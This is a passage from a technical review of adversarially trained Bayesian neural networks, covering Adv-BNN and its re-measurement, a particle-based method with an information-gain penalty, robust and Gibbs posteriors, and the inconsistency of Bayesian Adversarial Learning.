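Without the divergence term, the order of the two operations also determines whether randomness can help. When each network faces its own worst perturbation, the objective is an average of worst-case losses over $q$, so it is lowest when $q$ puts all its probability on the most robust network. When the networks share a perturbation, a mixture can do better than any of its members. In the example, A and B each have a worst-case loss of 3 alone, but an equal mixture of them has a worst-case loss of 1.5.

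A mean-field Gaussian can use this advantage only if networks close to each other in weight space have different weaknesses.

In code, the two objectives differ in where the program draws the weights. If it draws them once, runs the whole PGD attack on that network and then updates using the same draw, it trains on the average of the separate maxima. If it draws new weights at every PGD step, it approximates the shared maximum. Both take the same amount of computation, and a description such as "we trained the BNN on PGD examples" doesn't determine which objective was used.

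*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) starts from the loss instead of the ELBO. It defines an adversarial negative log-likelihood and builds a generalised posterior from it. Such a posterior needs a loss for every setting of the weights, so it is natural to maximise the loss over attacks separately for each setting.

### The loss in training and the loss at test time

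The likelihood term of the ELBO averages log-probabilities, so putting an attack inside it leads to the average loss. At test time the network averages probabilities first, and the strongest attack targets the loss of that average prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the second loss is never larger than the first at any given perturbation, so its maximum is never larger either:

$$\max_\delta L_{\text{pred}}\;\le\;\max_\delta L_{\text{avg}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_\delta L\big]$$

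For networks A and B above, a loss of 3 means the true label has a probability of 5%, and a loss of 0 means it has a probability of 100%. The averaged probability is 52.5% under either perturbation, which gives a loss of 0.64. With two classes, the averaged prediction is therefore correct under both perturbations, although the worst-case average loss is 1.5 and the average of the separate maxima is 3.

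Training on the average loss is therefore a cautious choice, as long as the attack finds the true maximum. If the worst average loss on an image is below ln 2, no perturbation within the budget can change the averaged prediction. However, the perturbation with the highest average loss may leave the averaged prediction correct, as in the earlier two-class attack example, and the update then trains on a harmless perturbation. Training on the loss of the average prediction would remove this mismatch, but the logarithm would then be outside the average and the first term would no longer be the one in the ELBO.

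PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so none of these guarantees carries over to a trained network.

### Zimmermann's re-measurement

In *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (July 2019), Zimmermann argued that the reported gain came from an attack that was too weak. He averaged the gradients of several draws of the weights at each step, instead of using one noisy draw. He used the published STL-10 network, averaged 40 draws for each prediction and ran the attacks for 150 steps. He left out the other two datasets because of problems in the published code.

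He also tuned the deterministic baseline and trained a third network, an Adv-BNN that uses the averaged attack in training.

| Network | Clean | One draw, 0.035 | Averaged, 0.035 | One draw, 0.07 | Averaged, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged attack in training | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

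(The deterministic network has only one gradient, so ordinary PGD is already the right attack for it.)

Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy is about the same as the baseline's at 0.035 and 2.2 points lower at 0.07. Zimmermann concluded there was no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust.

Liu and colleagues had tried to rule out a weak attack by increasing the number of PGD steps to 1,000, which hardly changed the accuracy. They argued that the noise in the gradients would cancel over many steps. But when the step size is fixed, the noise keeps moving the pixels however many steps the attack takes. In the earlier discussion of sampling noise, a single draw gave one pixel's gradient the wrong sign 38% of the time. If the budget is 8 brightness levels and each step moves that pixel by 2, every wrong sign after it reaches the limit moves it back, and in the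 long run it is on average about 5 levels from its original value. Averaging ten draws per step reduces the wrong signs to 17% and raises the long-run average to about 7.5 levels. Accuracy that stays flat as the number of steps grows is therefore weak evidence that an attack on a random network has reached its full strength.

The comment also has weaknesses. The tuned baseline gained 3.2 points of robust accuracy over the original one at 0.035 but lost 9.3 points of clean accuracy. Adv-BNN matches the tuned baseline's robustness at that budget with 6 points more clean accuracy, so a user who cares about both might still prefer Adv-BNN. When Adv-BNN also trains on the averaged attack, it has about the same clean accuracy as the baseline, and its robust accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 0.035 and 2.6 points higher at 0.07. With 8,000 test images, only the second difference exceeds sampling error.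 Zimmermann thinks the small advantage could come from the choice of training settings, but one run of each network isn't enough to tell.

### Ten networks instead of one Gaussian

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, accept that Adv-BNN improves little on ordinary adversarial training and attribute this to its posterior approximation. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, or modes, and they claim that Adv-BNN suffers from mode collapse, meaning that all its sampled networks come from around one mode. Adv-BNN's samples must do so because its approximate posterior is a Gaussian, which has only one mode. The same is true of a mean-field Gaussian trained on clean images, so adversarial training doesn't cause the collapse.

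They replace the Gaussian with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which represents the posterior by a fixed number of complete networks called particles. With $n$ particles, each update changes the weights $w_i$ of particle $i$ to

$$w_i-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}L(w_j)-\frac{\gamma}{n}\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $L(w_j)$ is the loss of particle $j$ on attacked images. The kernel $k(w_j,w_i)=\exp(-\|w_j-w_i\|^2/2h^2)$ measures how close two particles are, and $h$ is the median distance between particles. The first term lowers the loss by using the gradients of all the particles, with more weight on nearby ones. The second term pushes particles apart. Doan and colleagues use ten particles and a repulsion strength of $\gamma=0.01$.

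At the median distance, the kernel equals $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61. If all the particles are about equally far apart, the nine others together have 5.5 times the weight of a particle's own gradient. The first term therefore moves the particles in largely the same direction, while the repulsion and their different starting points keep them different.

During training, the attack averages the gradients of the ten particles at each step, so, like Adv-BNN, it searches for one perturbation with a high average loss.

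### The information-gain term

The second part of the method is a penalty based on information gain, which is the mutual information $\mathcal{I}(y;w)$ that measures epistemic uncertainty. Doan and colleagues conjecture that a robust network should gain the same information from an image whether or not someone has attacked it. They add the difference to the loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\big|\mathcal{I}(x)-\mathcal{I}(x+\delta)\big|$$

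The weight $\lambda$ is 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on STL-10. Identical particles would make both information gains zero and satisfy the penalty trivially, so the method needs the repulsion between particles.

The penalty discourages disagreement on attacked images, even when the alternative is that every network is wrong. Suppose two networks both give a clean image of a cat a 90% probability of showing a cat, so the information gain is zero. Under attack, one still gives 90% to cat, but the other gives 90% to dog. The average loss is 1.20 and the information gain is 0.37, so the total with $\lambda=5$ is 3.04. If the attack fooled both networks equally, the average loss would be 2.30 and the information gain would again be zero, so the total would be 2.30. The objective is therefore lower when both networks are wrong than when only one is, although it is lower still when both are right.

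The penalty may also interfere with detecting attacks. A BNN can flag an attacked image only if its uncertainty is higher on that image than on clean ones, and the penalty trains the network to remove this difference. Feng and colleagues point out that work on adversarially trained BNNs has looked at accuracy but hasn't tested systems that use the uncertainty.

### What the risk bound proves

Doan and colleagues offer a theorem in support of the method. They define the risk as the probability of a wrong label when one draws the label from the network's predicted probabilities, and they bound the gap between the risk on attacked images, $R_{\text{adv}}$, and the risk on clean ones, $R$. Write $p_c$ and $p_c'$ for the probabilities that weights $w$ give to class $c$ on the clean and the attacked image. The proof has three steps:

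1. If the label drawn for one image is right and the label drawn for the other is wrong, the two labels differ. The gap is therefore at most the probability that they differ, which is $1-\sum_c p_c\,p_c'$ for given weights.
2. By Jensen's inequality, $\sum_c p_c\,p_c'$ is at least $\exp(\sum_c p_c\ln p_c')$.
3. Averaging over the weights and subtracting the information-gain penalty inside the exponential gives the final bound:

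$$|R_{\text{adv}}-R|\le 1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_c p_c\ln p_c'\Big]-\lambda\big|\mathcal{I}(x)-\mathcal{I}(x+\delta)\big|\Big)\Big]$$

The bound is correct, but it is tightest at $\lambda=0$, without the information-gain penalty, because subtracting a positive number inside the exponential can only make the right-hand side larger. The theorem justifies making predictions on attacked images match those on clean ones, much as TRADES does, but it does not justify matching the information gains.

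An appendix restates the bound with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ in place of the cross-entropy and describes this version as tighter. The restated bound is false in general. Suppose there are two classes and all the particles are identical, so both information gains are zero. If the true label's probability falls from 50% to 40% under attack, the risk rises by 0.10. The divergence is 0.020, so the restated bound allows a rise of only 0.020. The cross-entropy bound gives 0.51, which is valid but loose.

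Even the valid version of the bound is weaker than "provably" suggests. It limits only the gap between the risks on clean and attacked images, so a network that is equally bad on both satisfies it easily. It also applies only to the attacked images used to compute it, so it gives no guarantee about the worst case, which PGD may miss.

### Results of the particle method

Doan and colleagues used the same architectures as Liu and colleagues and a nearly identical training budget. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD, averaging gradients over the sampled networks. The STL-10 rows show what each part of the method adds.

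| Dataset and method | Clean | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, particles and information gain | 83.6% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 16.9% |
| STL-10, adversarial training | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 47.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| STL-10, particles only | 63.6% | 54.2% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
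| STL-10, particles and information gain | 64.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

The table also gives a second re-measurement of Adv-BNN. On CIFAR-10 at 0.035, its robust accuracy is 37.7% instead of the 45.4% first reported, which reduces its lead over adversarial training from 14.3 to 6.6 points. At 0.07, it is now less accurate than adversarial training. On STL-10, its accuracies of 31.4% and 9.1% are close to the 30.3% and 8.6% that Zimmermann measured, which is good evidence that the averaged attack gives reproducible results.

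The figures for adversarial training exactly match those in the Adv-BNN paper, so the baseline has none of Zimmermann's tuning. Against his baseline, Adv-BNN would lead by 0.8 points on STL-10 at 0.035. The particle method with information gain would still lead by 17.6 points, too much for such tuning to explain.

Several checks gave evidence against simple gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.035, FGSM was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 55.7%, and the black-box Square Attack was much weaker, leaving it at 78.9%. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to as many as 100 made little difference. Accuracy stayed above 83% under ℓ2 attacks, but this shows very little because the test reused the same numerical budgets, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.07 is about a seventh of the usual 0.5.

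Doan and colleagues also attacked single particles at a budget of 0.015, about half the training budget, and tested each attack on all the other particles. Every particle had 0% accuracy against its own attack, while the others classified most of the same images correctly. If those figures cover all the test images, each particle alone is much less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network, which has 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that budget. The combined robustness would then come almost entirely from differences between the particles, as with networks A and B above.

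This makes the choice of test attack especially important. An attack on the average loss works mostly on particles it has already fooled, but an attack on ten diverse networks needs to fool the remaining ones. The 50.2% on CIFAR-10 could fall considerably or hold under an attack on the loss of the average prediction.

### Training cost with sampled weights

Adv-BNN stores two numbers per weight instead of one, but Liu and colleagues say that the total training time hardly increases. With ten attack steps and one draw of the weights per step, an update needs 11 gradient computations per image, the same as for a deterministic network. Averaging ten draws per step would raise this to 101. In testing, however, using only one draw per step made the network look more robust than it was.

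The particle method needs about 100 gradient computations for the attack and ten for the updates, plus passes over the clean images for the information gain. It also stores ten complete networks. The attack of Däubener and colleagues, which replaces the sampled weights with their means, would bring the attack on a Gaussian posterior back to ten gradient computations. It has no obvious counterpart for separate particles, because averaging the weights of ten unrelated networks does not usually produce a useful one.

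Prediction takes longer too. Adv-BNN needs 10 to 20 passes through the network for a stable answer, and the particle method needs ten.

### Do the Bayesian weights add anything?

Separating the effect of Bayesian weights from that of adversarial training requires four networks: deterministic and Bayesian, each with and without adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained all four. Bayesian weights alone gave no robustness, adversarial training alone gave some, and the combination gave the most. But the Bayesian networks faced a noisier attack than the deterministic ones, so the comparison between the combination and adversarial training alone wasn't fair. With the attack corrected, Bayesian weights add between 0 and 7 points at 0.035. The 7-point gain is on CIFAR-10, where nobody has repeated the comparison with a tuned baseline.

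Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues (2021) also combined variational inference with adversarial training in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They tested their model, BDAV, on CIFAR-10 and a set of aircraft photographs. According to Feng and colleagues, the improvement was small, and there is no public code to check it.

The gain from particles is larger, but the particle method uses ten networks and roughly ten times the computation, whereas Adv-BNN uses one Gaussian. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble of ten deterministic networks, trained adversarially from different random starts and attacked through their average. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from approximating a posterior and how much from averaging ten networks. The information-gain term accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement over Adv-BNN on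 STL-10 at 0.035, but it isn't part of Bayesian inference, and one could apply it to an ordinary ensemble just as easily.

Robust overfitting could also explain the difference. STL-10 and ImageNet-143 are small datasets, and adversarially trained networks overfit them easily. Random weights and the divergence penalty both discourage this. If the baselines were trained past their peak robustness, early stopping might have recovered some of the difference without any distribution over weights.

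Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Adv-BNN: it is unclear whether it adds any robustness beyond that of adversarial training. They reviewed these defences without attacking them again. None of the evaluations described here used the full AutoAttack or targeted the loss of the average prediction, so even the corrected figures are only upper bounds on robustness.

Robust accuracy is also modest in absolute terms. The best of these BNNs reached 50.2% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.035, while the early-stopped deterministic network of Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 53.42% under the much stronger AutoAttack at 8/255. That network is larger and was attacked with a slightly smaller budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about Bayesian methods as such. Still, someone who only wants a robust classifier has so far had no reason to choose an adversarially trained BNN.

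## Is the distribution learned by adversarial training still a posterior?

A Bayesian network's uncertainty gets its meaning from the posterior, so it matters what adversarial training does to the posterior. Liu and colleagues presented Adv-BNN as a way to "formally learn the posterior distribution" of a network under attack. Feng and colleagues deny that it does this, arguing that Adv-BNN, the particle method of Doan and colleagues, and a certified training method by Wicker and colleagues all depart from standard Bayesian inference.

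### The objection

Their argument has four steps:

1. Maximising the ELBO approximates the posterior because, for fixed data, the ELBO and the divergence add up to a constant.
2. Adversarial training changes the training inputs at every update.
3. The objective and the divergence from the original posterior therefore no longer add up to a constant.
4. So the $q$ that maximises the new objective does not approximate the posterior of the original model.

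In the first example, weight settings A and B have equal priors and posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose attacks lower their likelihoods from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.15. If $q$ starts at the exact posterior, adversarial training can raise its objective from −1.535 to −1.492 by moving $q$ to 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B. The divergence of $q$ from the true posterior then rises from zero to 0.049.

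The conclusion is correct, but it concerns only the original posterior. In the example, $q$ moves to 0.667 and 0.333, which are exactly the attacked likelihoods multiplied by the prior and rescaled to sum to one. Changing the data does not by itself prevent $q$ from approximating a posterior, because a fixed set of altered images would have its own posterior. It is harder to say what $q$ approximates when the images change along with the weights.

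### Worst-case likelihoods do not sum to one

For given weights, the probabilities that a likelihood assigns to the possible labels sum to one. The worst-case likelihood is the lowest probability that the weights give to the observed label within the budget, and its values over the possible labels can sum to less than one. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 within the budget. If the observed label is class 1, the attacker lowers its probability to 0.6. If the label is class 2, the attacker raises the probability of class 1 to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for class 2. The two worst-case likelihoods sum to 0.7.

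In general,

$$\sum_y\,\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}p(y\mid x+\delta,w)\;\le\;1$$

with equality only if the prediction is the same everywhere within the budget. Each label faces its own attack, so the probabilities in the sum come from different inputs. The more an attacker can move the prediction, the more probability is missing.

One way to restore the total is to assign the missing 0.3 to a third outcome, "no label". Bayes' rule then works as usual and gives the same result as using the worst-case likelihoods directly, because the third outcome never occurs in the training data. But the model then predicts that 30% of such images have no label, although every image in the dataset has one.

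Another way is to divide by the sum, which turns 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.86 and 0.14. Sabanayagam and colleagues, in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, mention that making the likelihood robust before normalising it would lead back to standard Bayesian inference. However, dividing by the sum can defeat the purpose of training on the worst case. Suppose one network always gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, while another gives it anything from 0.5 to 0.99 under attack. On an image of class 1, the steady network is better in the worst case, with 0.9 against 0.5. After division, the second network scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) = 0.98 and the steady one still scores 0.9, so the posterior would favour the network that is easier to attack.

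### Whether the attack depends on $q$

Without normalisation, the worst-case likelihood can still define a fixed target for training, provided that each setting of the weights faces its own worst perturbation. Multiplying it by the prior gives the distribution

$$p_\epsilon(w)=\frac{1}{Z_\epsilon}\,p(w)\prod_i\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)$$

where $Z_\epsilon$ makes the total equal to one. This is a robust posterior. The derivation of the ELBO then goes through as before:

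$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_i\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)=\log Z_\epsilon-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\epsilon\big)$$

$Z_\epsilon$ depends only on the prior, the clean data and the budget, so it does not change during training. Raising the objective therefore brings $q$ closer to $p_\epsilon$ by the same amount.

This fails when all the weights share one perturbation, because the attacker chooses it by looking at $q$. Take two networks with equal prior probability and these losses:

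| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 | Own worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of network A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of network B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With separate attacks, the worst-case likelihoods are $e^{-3}$ for A and $e^{-2}$ for B, so the robust posterior assigns 27% probability to A and 73% to B, regardless of the current $q$.

With a shared attack, the attacker prefers perturbation 1 when $q$ puts more than 40% of its probability on A, and perturbation 2 when it puts less. The posterior given perturbation 1 puts 5% on A, so the attacker switches to perturbation 2. The posterior given perturbation 2 puts 88% on A, so the attacker switches back to perturbation 1.

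The shared objective is largest when $q$ puts 40% on A, where both perturbations cause the same average loss. But 40% is not the posterior for either attacked input. Averaging the log-likelihoods under the two perturbations with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 reproduces it, but those weights come from solving the game between $q$ and the attacker. The objective also doesn't measure the divergence from this optimum, since moving from 50% on A to 40% raises the objective by 0.280 but lowers the divergence by only 0.020.

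The objection is harder to answer for Adv-BNN and the particle method than for adversarial training in general, because both use a shared attack. The information-gain penalty makes it harder still, since mutual information depends on the whole of $q$ and is not an average of losses over individual networks. A program that draws the weights once per update and attacks that one network would instead train $q$ towards the robust posterior.

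Langevin sampling adds noise to each gradient step, so the weights move around the posterior instead of settling at its peak. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) applies it to a mixture of clean and attacked data, and claims that the samples come from the posterior given that mixture. This is true if the mixture is fixed. If the attacks are recomputed as the weights change, there is no fixed dataset to condition on, but Danskin's theorem can still give a target distribution. When the attack finds the unique worst perturbation each time, small Langevin steps sample from a distribution proportional to the prior times the clean and worst-case likelihoods, which is another robust posterior.

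### The reply from generalised Bayesian inference

Generalised Bayesian inference drops the requirement that the likelihood be a probability distribution. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $\rho$ that minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the divergence from the prior. This description still makes sense if another loss $\mathcal{L}$ replaces the negative log-likelihood, and the minimiser has an explicit form, called the Gibbs posterior:

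$$\arg\min_\rho\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\mathcal{L}(w,D)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big\}\;\propto\;p(w)\,e^{-\mathcal{L}(w,D)}$$

Sabanayagam and colleagues take this approach from Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, who also allow other divergences and restricted families of distributions. One motivation is that people often choose a likelihood for convenience, and the corresponding loss may not be robust. If the loss is the worst-case negative log-likelihood, the Gibbs posterior is the robust posterior $p_\epsilon$ above.

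On this view, adversarial training does not approximate the original posterior, but its result still has a principled definition. As with Bayes' rule, updating the robust posterior on one example and then another gives the same distribution as updating on both at once, because its loss is a sum over training examples.

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe four possible losses, which insert the worst case into the variational formula in different ways, depending on which normalising constants it affects. All four give the ordinary posterior when the budget is zero, but they differ when it is positive. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose their loss partly because it is tractable.

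### Robust linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to solve the attack exactly. The model predicts $w^\top x$, and the observed $y$ differs from this by Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves $x$ a distance $\epsilon$ along $w$ or in the opposite direction, whichever takes the prediction further from $y$. Up to a constant, the loss on one example is

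$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\big|y-w^\top x\big|+\epsilon\|w\|_2\Big)^2$$

The attack raises the prediction by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ if it is already too high and lowers it by the same amount if it is too low. For related models such as logistic and Poisson regression, the worst perturbation is also one of these two, so trying both is enough to find it.

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a cross term, and $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$. The last term acts like a stronger Gaussian prior centred at zero. With $n$ examples, it adds $n\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$ to the prior's precision, the inverse of its variance. Because this penalty grows in proportion to $n$, its influence doesn't fade as data accumulate, as an ordinary prior's does.

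For a small example, take a single data point with $x=y=1$, noise of variance 1, a standard normal prior on a single weight $w$, and $\epsilon=0.5$. Without an attack, the posterior mode minimises $\tfrac12(1-w)^2+\tfrac12w^2$, which gives $w=0.5$. For $w$ between 0 and 1 the prediction is too low, so the attacker reduces $x$ to 0.5. The function to minimise becomes

$$\tfrac12(1-0.5w)^2+\tfrac12w^2$$

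Its slope, $-0.5+1.25w$, is zero at $w=0.4$. The mode moves from 0.5 to 0.4 because a smaller weight makes the prediction less sensitive to changes in the input.

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the robust posterior on seven regression datasets, drawing samples with a self-tuning form of HMC. They standardised the data and used a budget of 0.1 for both training and testing. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

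| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.1586 | 1.1729 | 1.2539 | 1.2178 |
| Air Foil | 1.1656 | 1.1690 | 1.2194 | 1.2175 |
| Air Quality | 0.9665 | 0.9670 | 0.9826 | 0.9792 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0231 | 1.0228 | 1.0552 | 1.0469 |
| California Housing | 1.1193 | 1.1267 | 1.1910 | 1.1769 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.9709 | 0.9731 | 0.9996 | 0.9945 |
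| Wine Quality | 1.2339 | 1.2322 | 1.2696 | 1.2627 |

The robust posterior does better under attack on all seven datasets. On Abalone, the attack raises the loss by 0.095 for the ordinary posterior but only 0.045 for the robust one. Most of the other gains are small, and only the gains on Abalone and California Housing exceed twice the standard deviation over five runs.

The robust posterior has a slightly lower clean loss on two datasets but a higher one on the other five. This gives limited support to Sabanayagam and colleagues' suggestion that Bayesian models may not always face a severe trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Linear models with such a small budget are also very different from image classifiers, so these results mainly show that the definition works as intended where the attack has an exact solution.

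### What the bounds guarantee

Sabanayagam and colleagues also derive PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average loss on new data when one draws the weights from a distribution such as a posterior. Let $r_\epsilon(w)$ be the average worst-case loss on the $n$ training examples and $R_\epsilon(w)$ the expected worst-case loss on new data. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the choice of training data, every distribution $\rho$ satisfies

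$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R_\epsilon(w)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\rho[r_\epsilon(w)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p(w))+\ln(1/\beta)}{n}+\psi$$

where $\psi$ accounts for how much the loss varies. The robust posterior minimises the right-hand side, since $\psi$ and $\beta$ do not depend on $\rho$ and the other terms, multiplied by $n$, are the objective that defines it. This is a better argument for the robust posterior than tractability, because it gives a reason to use this distribution that doesn't depend on treating the worst-case likelihood as a real one.

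The bound holds for an attacker who sees the sampled weights before choosing a perturbation, so it also holds for the weaker attacker who must choose one perturbation for all of them.

In practice the bounds are loose. The formula for $\psi$ always gives a value above 1, which does not shrink with more data, whereas every measured loss in the table is below 1.3. The prior must also be narrow. When the noise has variance 1, the inputs have an average squared length of 1 and the budget is 0.5, the prior's variance must be below 0.4, which excludes the one-weight example above. The derivation also assumes that a linear model with Gaussian noise generated the data.

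Sabanayagam and colleagues give a similar bound for the ordinary posterior under attack. With a prior variance of $\sigma_p^2$ and $d$ weights, it has an extra term:

$$\frac{d\,\epsilon^2\sigma_p^2}{\sigma^2-2n\epsilon^2\sigma_p^2}$$

This bound makes sense only while its denominator is positive. With the synthetic test's noise variance of 1/9 and prior variance of 0.01, and a budget of 0.1, the limit is 555 training examples. The bound for the robust posterior has no such term when the training and test budgets are the same, so it remains usable with more data.

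### What the reply gives up

If the weights are drawn from the prior and the labels from the likelihood, the posterior is calibrated, meaning that intervals with 90% posterior probability contain the true weights 90% of the time on average. The robust posterior replaces the likelihood that generated the data with a different function, so it loses this guarantee even when the original model is correct.

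In the one-weight example, the ordinary posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while the robust posterior has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The robust posterior is narrower even though the attack adds no information about $w$. If the prior and noise model are right, the true weight typically lies about 0.71 from the robust posterior's mean, so a user who trusts the standard deviation of 0.58 would be overconfident.

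More data do not fix this. Suppose the true weight is 1, every input is 1, and the noise variance and budget are as before. As the data grow, the ordinary posterior narrows around 1, while the robust posterior narrows around 0.52. The weight 0.52 has the lowest expected loss under attack, so the robust posterior suits someone who only wants robust predictions. However, it no longer describes uncertainty about the weight that generated the data.

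The width of the learned distribution is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a loss leaves the best weights unchanged but makes the Gibbs posterior narrower. In ordinary inference the probability model fixes the scale, because doubling the log-likelihood would count every example twice. The worst-case loss keeps the scale of the original likelihood, but no probability model justifies that scale. Adv-BNN effectively changes the scale by multiplying the divergence by 1/50. The experiments of Sabanayagam and colleagues compare average losses, which do not show whether the width is right.

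The evidence also loses its usual meaning. It is normally the probability of the observed labels under the model, averaged over the prior, and researchers use it to compare models. In the one-weight example, the evidence for $y=1$ is 0.220, and its counterpart under attack, $Z_\epsilon$, is 0.171. $Z_\epsilon$ sums to only 0.70 over all possible values of $y$, whereas the evidence sums to 1, so a low $Z_\epsilon$ can mean either that the model fits the data badly or that it is sensitive to attack. Choosing the attack budget to maximise $Z_\epsilon$ would never favour a positive budget, because the worst-case likelihood never exceeds the clean one. $Z_\epsilon$ is still useful in the PAC-Bayes bound, whose data-dependent part is $-\frac{1}{n}\ln Z_\epsilon$.

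Feng and colleagues want defences to be consistent with Bayesian inference, and they want researchers to test uncertainty as well as accuracy. A robust posterior is not consistent with Bayesian inference, at least not in their sense. Its uncertainty may still be reliable, but finding out would require measuring calibration on both clean and attacked inputs.

### Bayesian Adversarial Learning

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, objected that adversarial training prepares a network for a single estimate of the worst case and ignores attackers who go beyond the assumed limits. Their method, BAL, puts a distribution on the attacker's data as well as on the weights and samples both, so that training also covers stronger attacks.

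BAL treats training as a game over an attacked dataset $\tilde D$. Each player has a conditional distribution:

$$\text{learner:}\quad p(w\mid\tilde D)\propto e^{-L(\tilde D,w)}\,p(w)$$

$$\text{attacker:}\quad p(\tilde D\mid w,D)\propto e^{L(\tilde D,w)-\lambda c(\tilde D,D)}$$

The learner favors weights with a low loss on the attacked data. The attacker favors data with a high value of the loss minus $\lambda c$, where $c$ penalizes distance from the clean data $D$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the attacks closer to the clean data. Unlike PGD, this attacker has no hard limit on how far it can move the data, and it sometimes draws a weak attack.

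The method alternates between drawing weights given the attacked data and drawing attacked data given the weights. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from the joint distribution of several unknowns. It is valid when both conditional distributions come from the same joint distribution.

Ye and Zhu reported that BAL outperformed existing adversarial training methods. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called it slightly better than the baselines on Fashion-MNIST and traffic-sign recognition. The reviewer also complained that the paper did not analyse the joint posterior behind the two conditionals, which made it hard to understand what distribution over the weights the method was learning.

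### The inconsistency proof

Seven years later, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, proved that there is no such joint posterior. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that one joint distribution of $w$ and $\tilde D$ has both conditionals.
2. To match the learner's conditional, it must have the form $e^{-L(\tilde D,w)}\,p(w)\,g(\tilde D,D)$, where $g$ does not depend on $w$.
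3. For fixed $w$, this makes the attacker's conditional proportional to $e^{-L(\tilde D,w)}\,g(\tilde D,D)$.
4. BAL's attacker instead uses $e^{L(\tilde D,w)-\lambda c(\tilde D,D)}$. For the two to agree, $g$ would have to be proportional to $e^{2L(\tilde D,w)-\lambda c(\tilde D,D)}$, which depends on $w$ and contradicts step 2.

The two conditionals conflict because $L$ has opposite signs in them. Combinations of weights and attacked data with a high joint loss are unlikely under the learner's conditional but likely under the attacker's. The conditionals can be consistent only if the loss is the sum of a part that depends only on the weights and a part that depends only on the data. Each attack would then be equally likely against every network, which is not true of real networks.

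Networks A and B from the table of losses above show the size of the conflict. Writing $p(A, 1)$ for the joint probability of network A and perturbation 1, the ratio $\frac{p(A,1)\,p(B,2)}{p(A,2)\,p(B,1)}$ has only one value in any joint distribution. With equal priors and equal attack costs, the learner's conditional makes this ratio $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and the attacker's makes it $e^{5}$, or about 148, so no single joint distribution can have both conditionals.

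The sampler can still settle down. For these two networks, alternating between the conditionals produces A in 46% of the draws in the long run. This percentage depends on the sampling procedure, however. A sampler that takes only a tiny Langevin step in the weights before each new attack would have a different target:

$$\frac{p(w)}{\int e^{L(\tilde D,w)-\lambda c(\tilde D,D)}\,d\tilde D}$$

For A and B, this formula gives A a probability of 28%. If the two conditionals came from one joint distribution, both procedures would give the same distribution over the weights.

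In other models the sampler may not converge at all. The reviewer had compared BAL to *Bayesian GAN* (2017), a Bayesian version of a system in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Bayesian GAN also samples the two networks' weights from separate conditionals. Xi'an, in *Bayesian GANs [#2]*, a post on a statistics blog, tried this kind of alternation on a toy model with one parameter for each player, and found no convergence because the chain has no stationary distribution. The toy model used flat priors, which do not have a finite total probability and can cause such failures themselves. The example is a reason to be cautious about building a sampler this way, but it does not show whether BAL converges.

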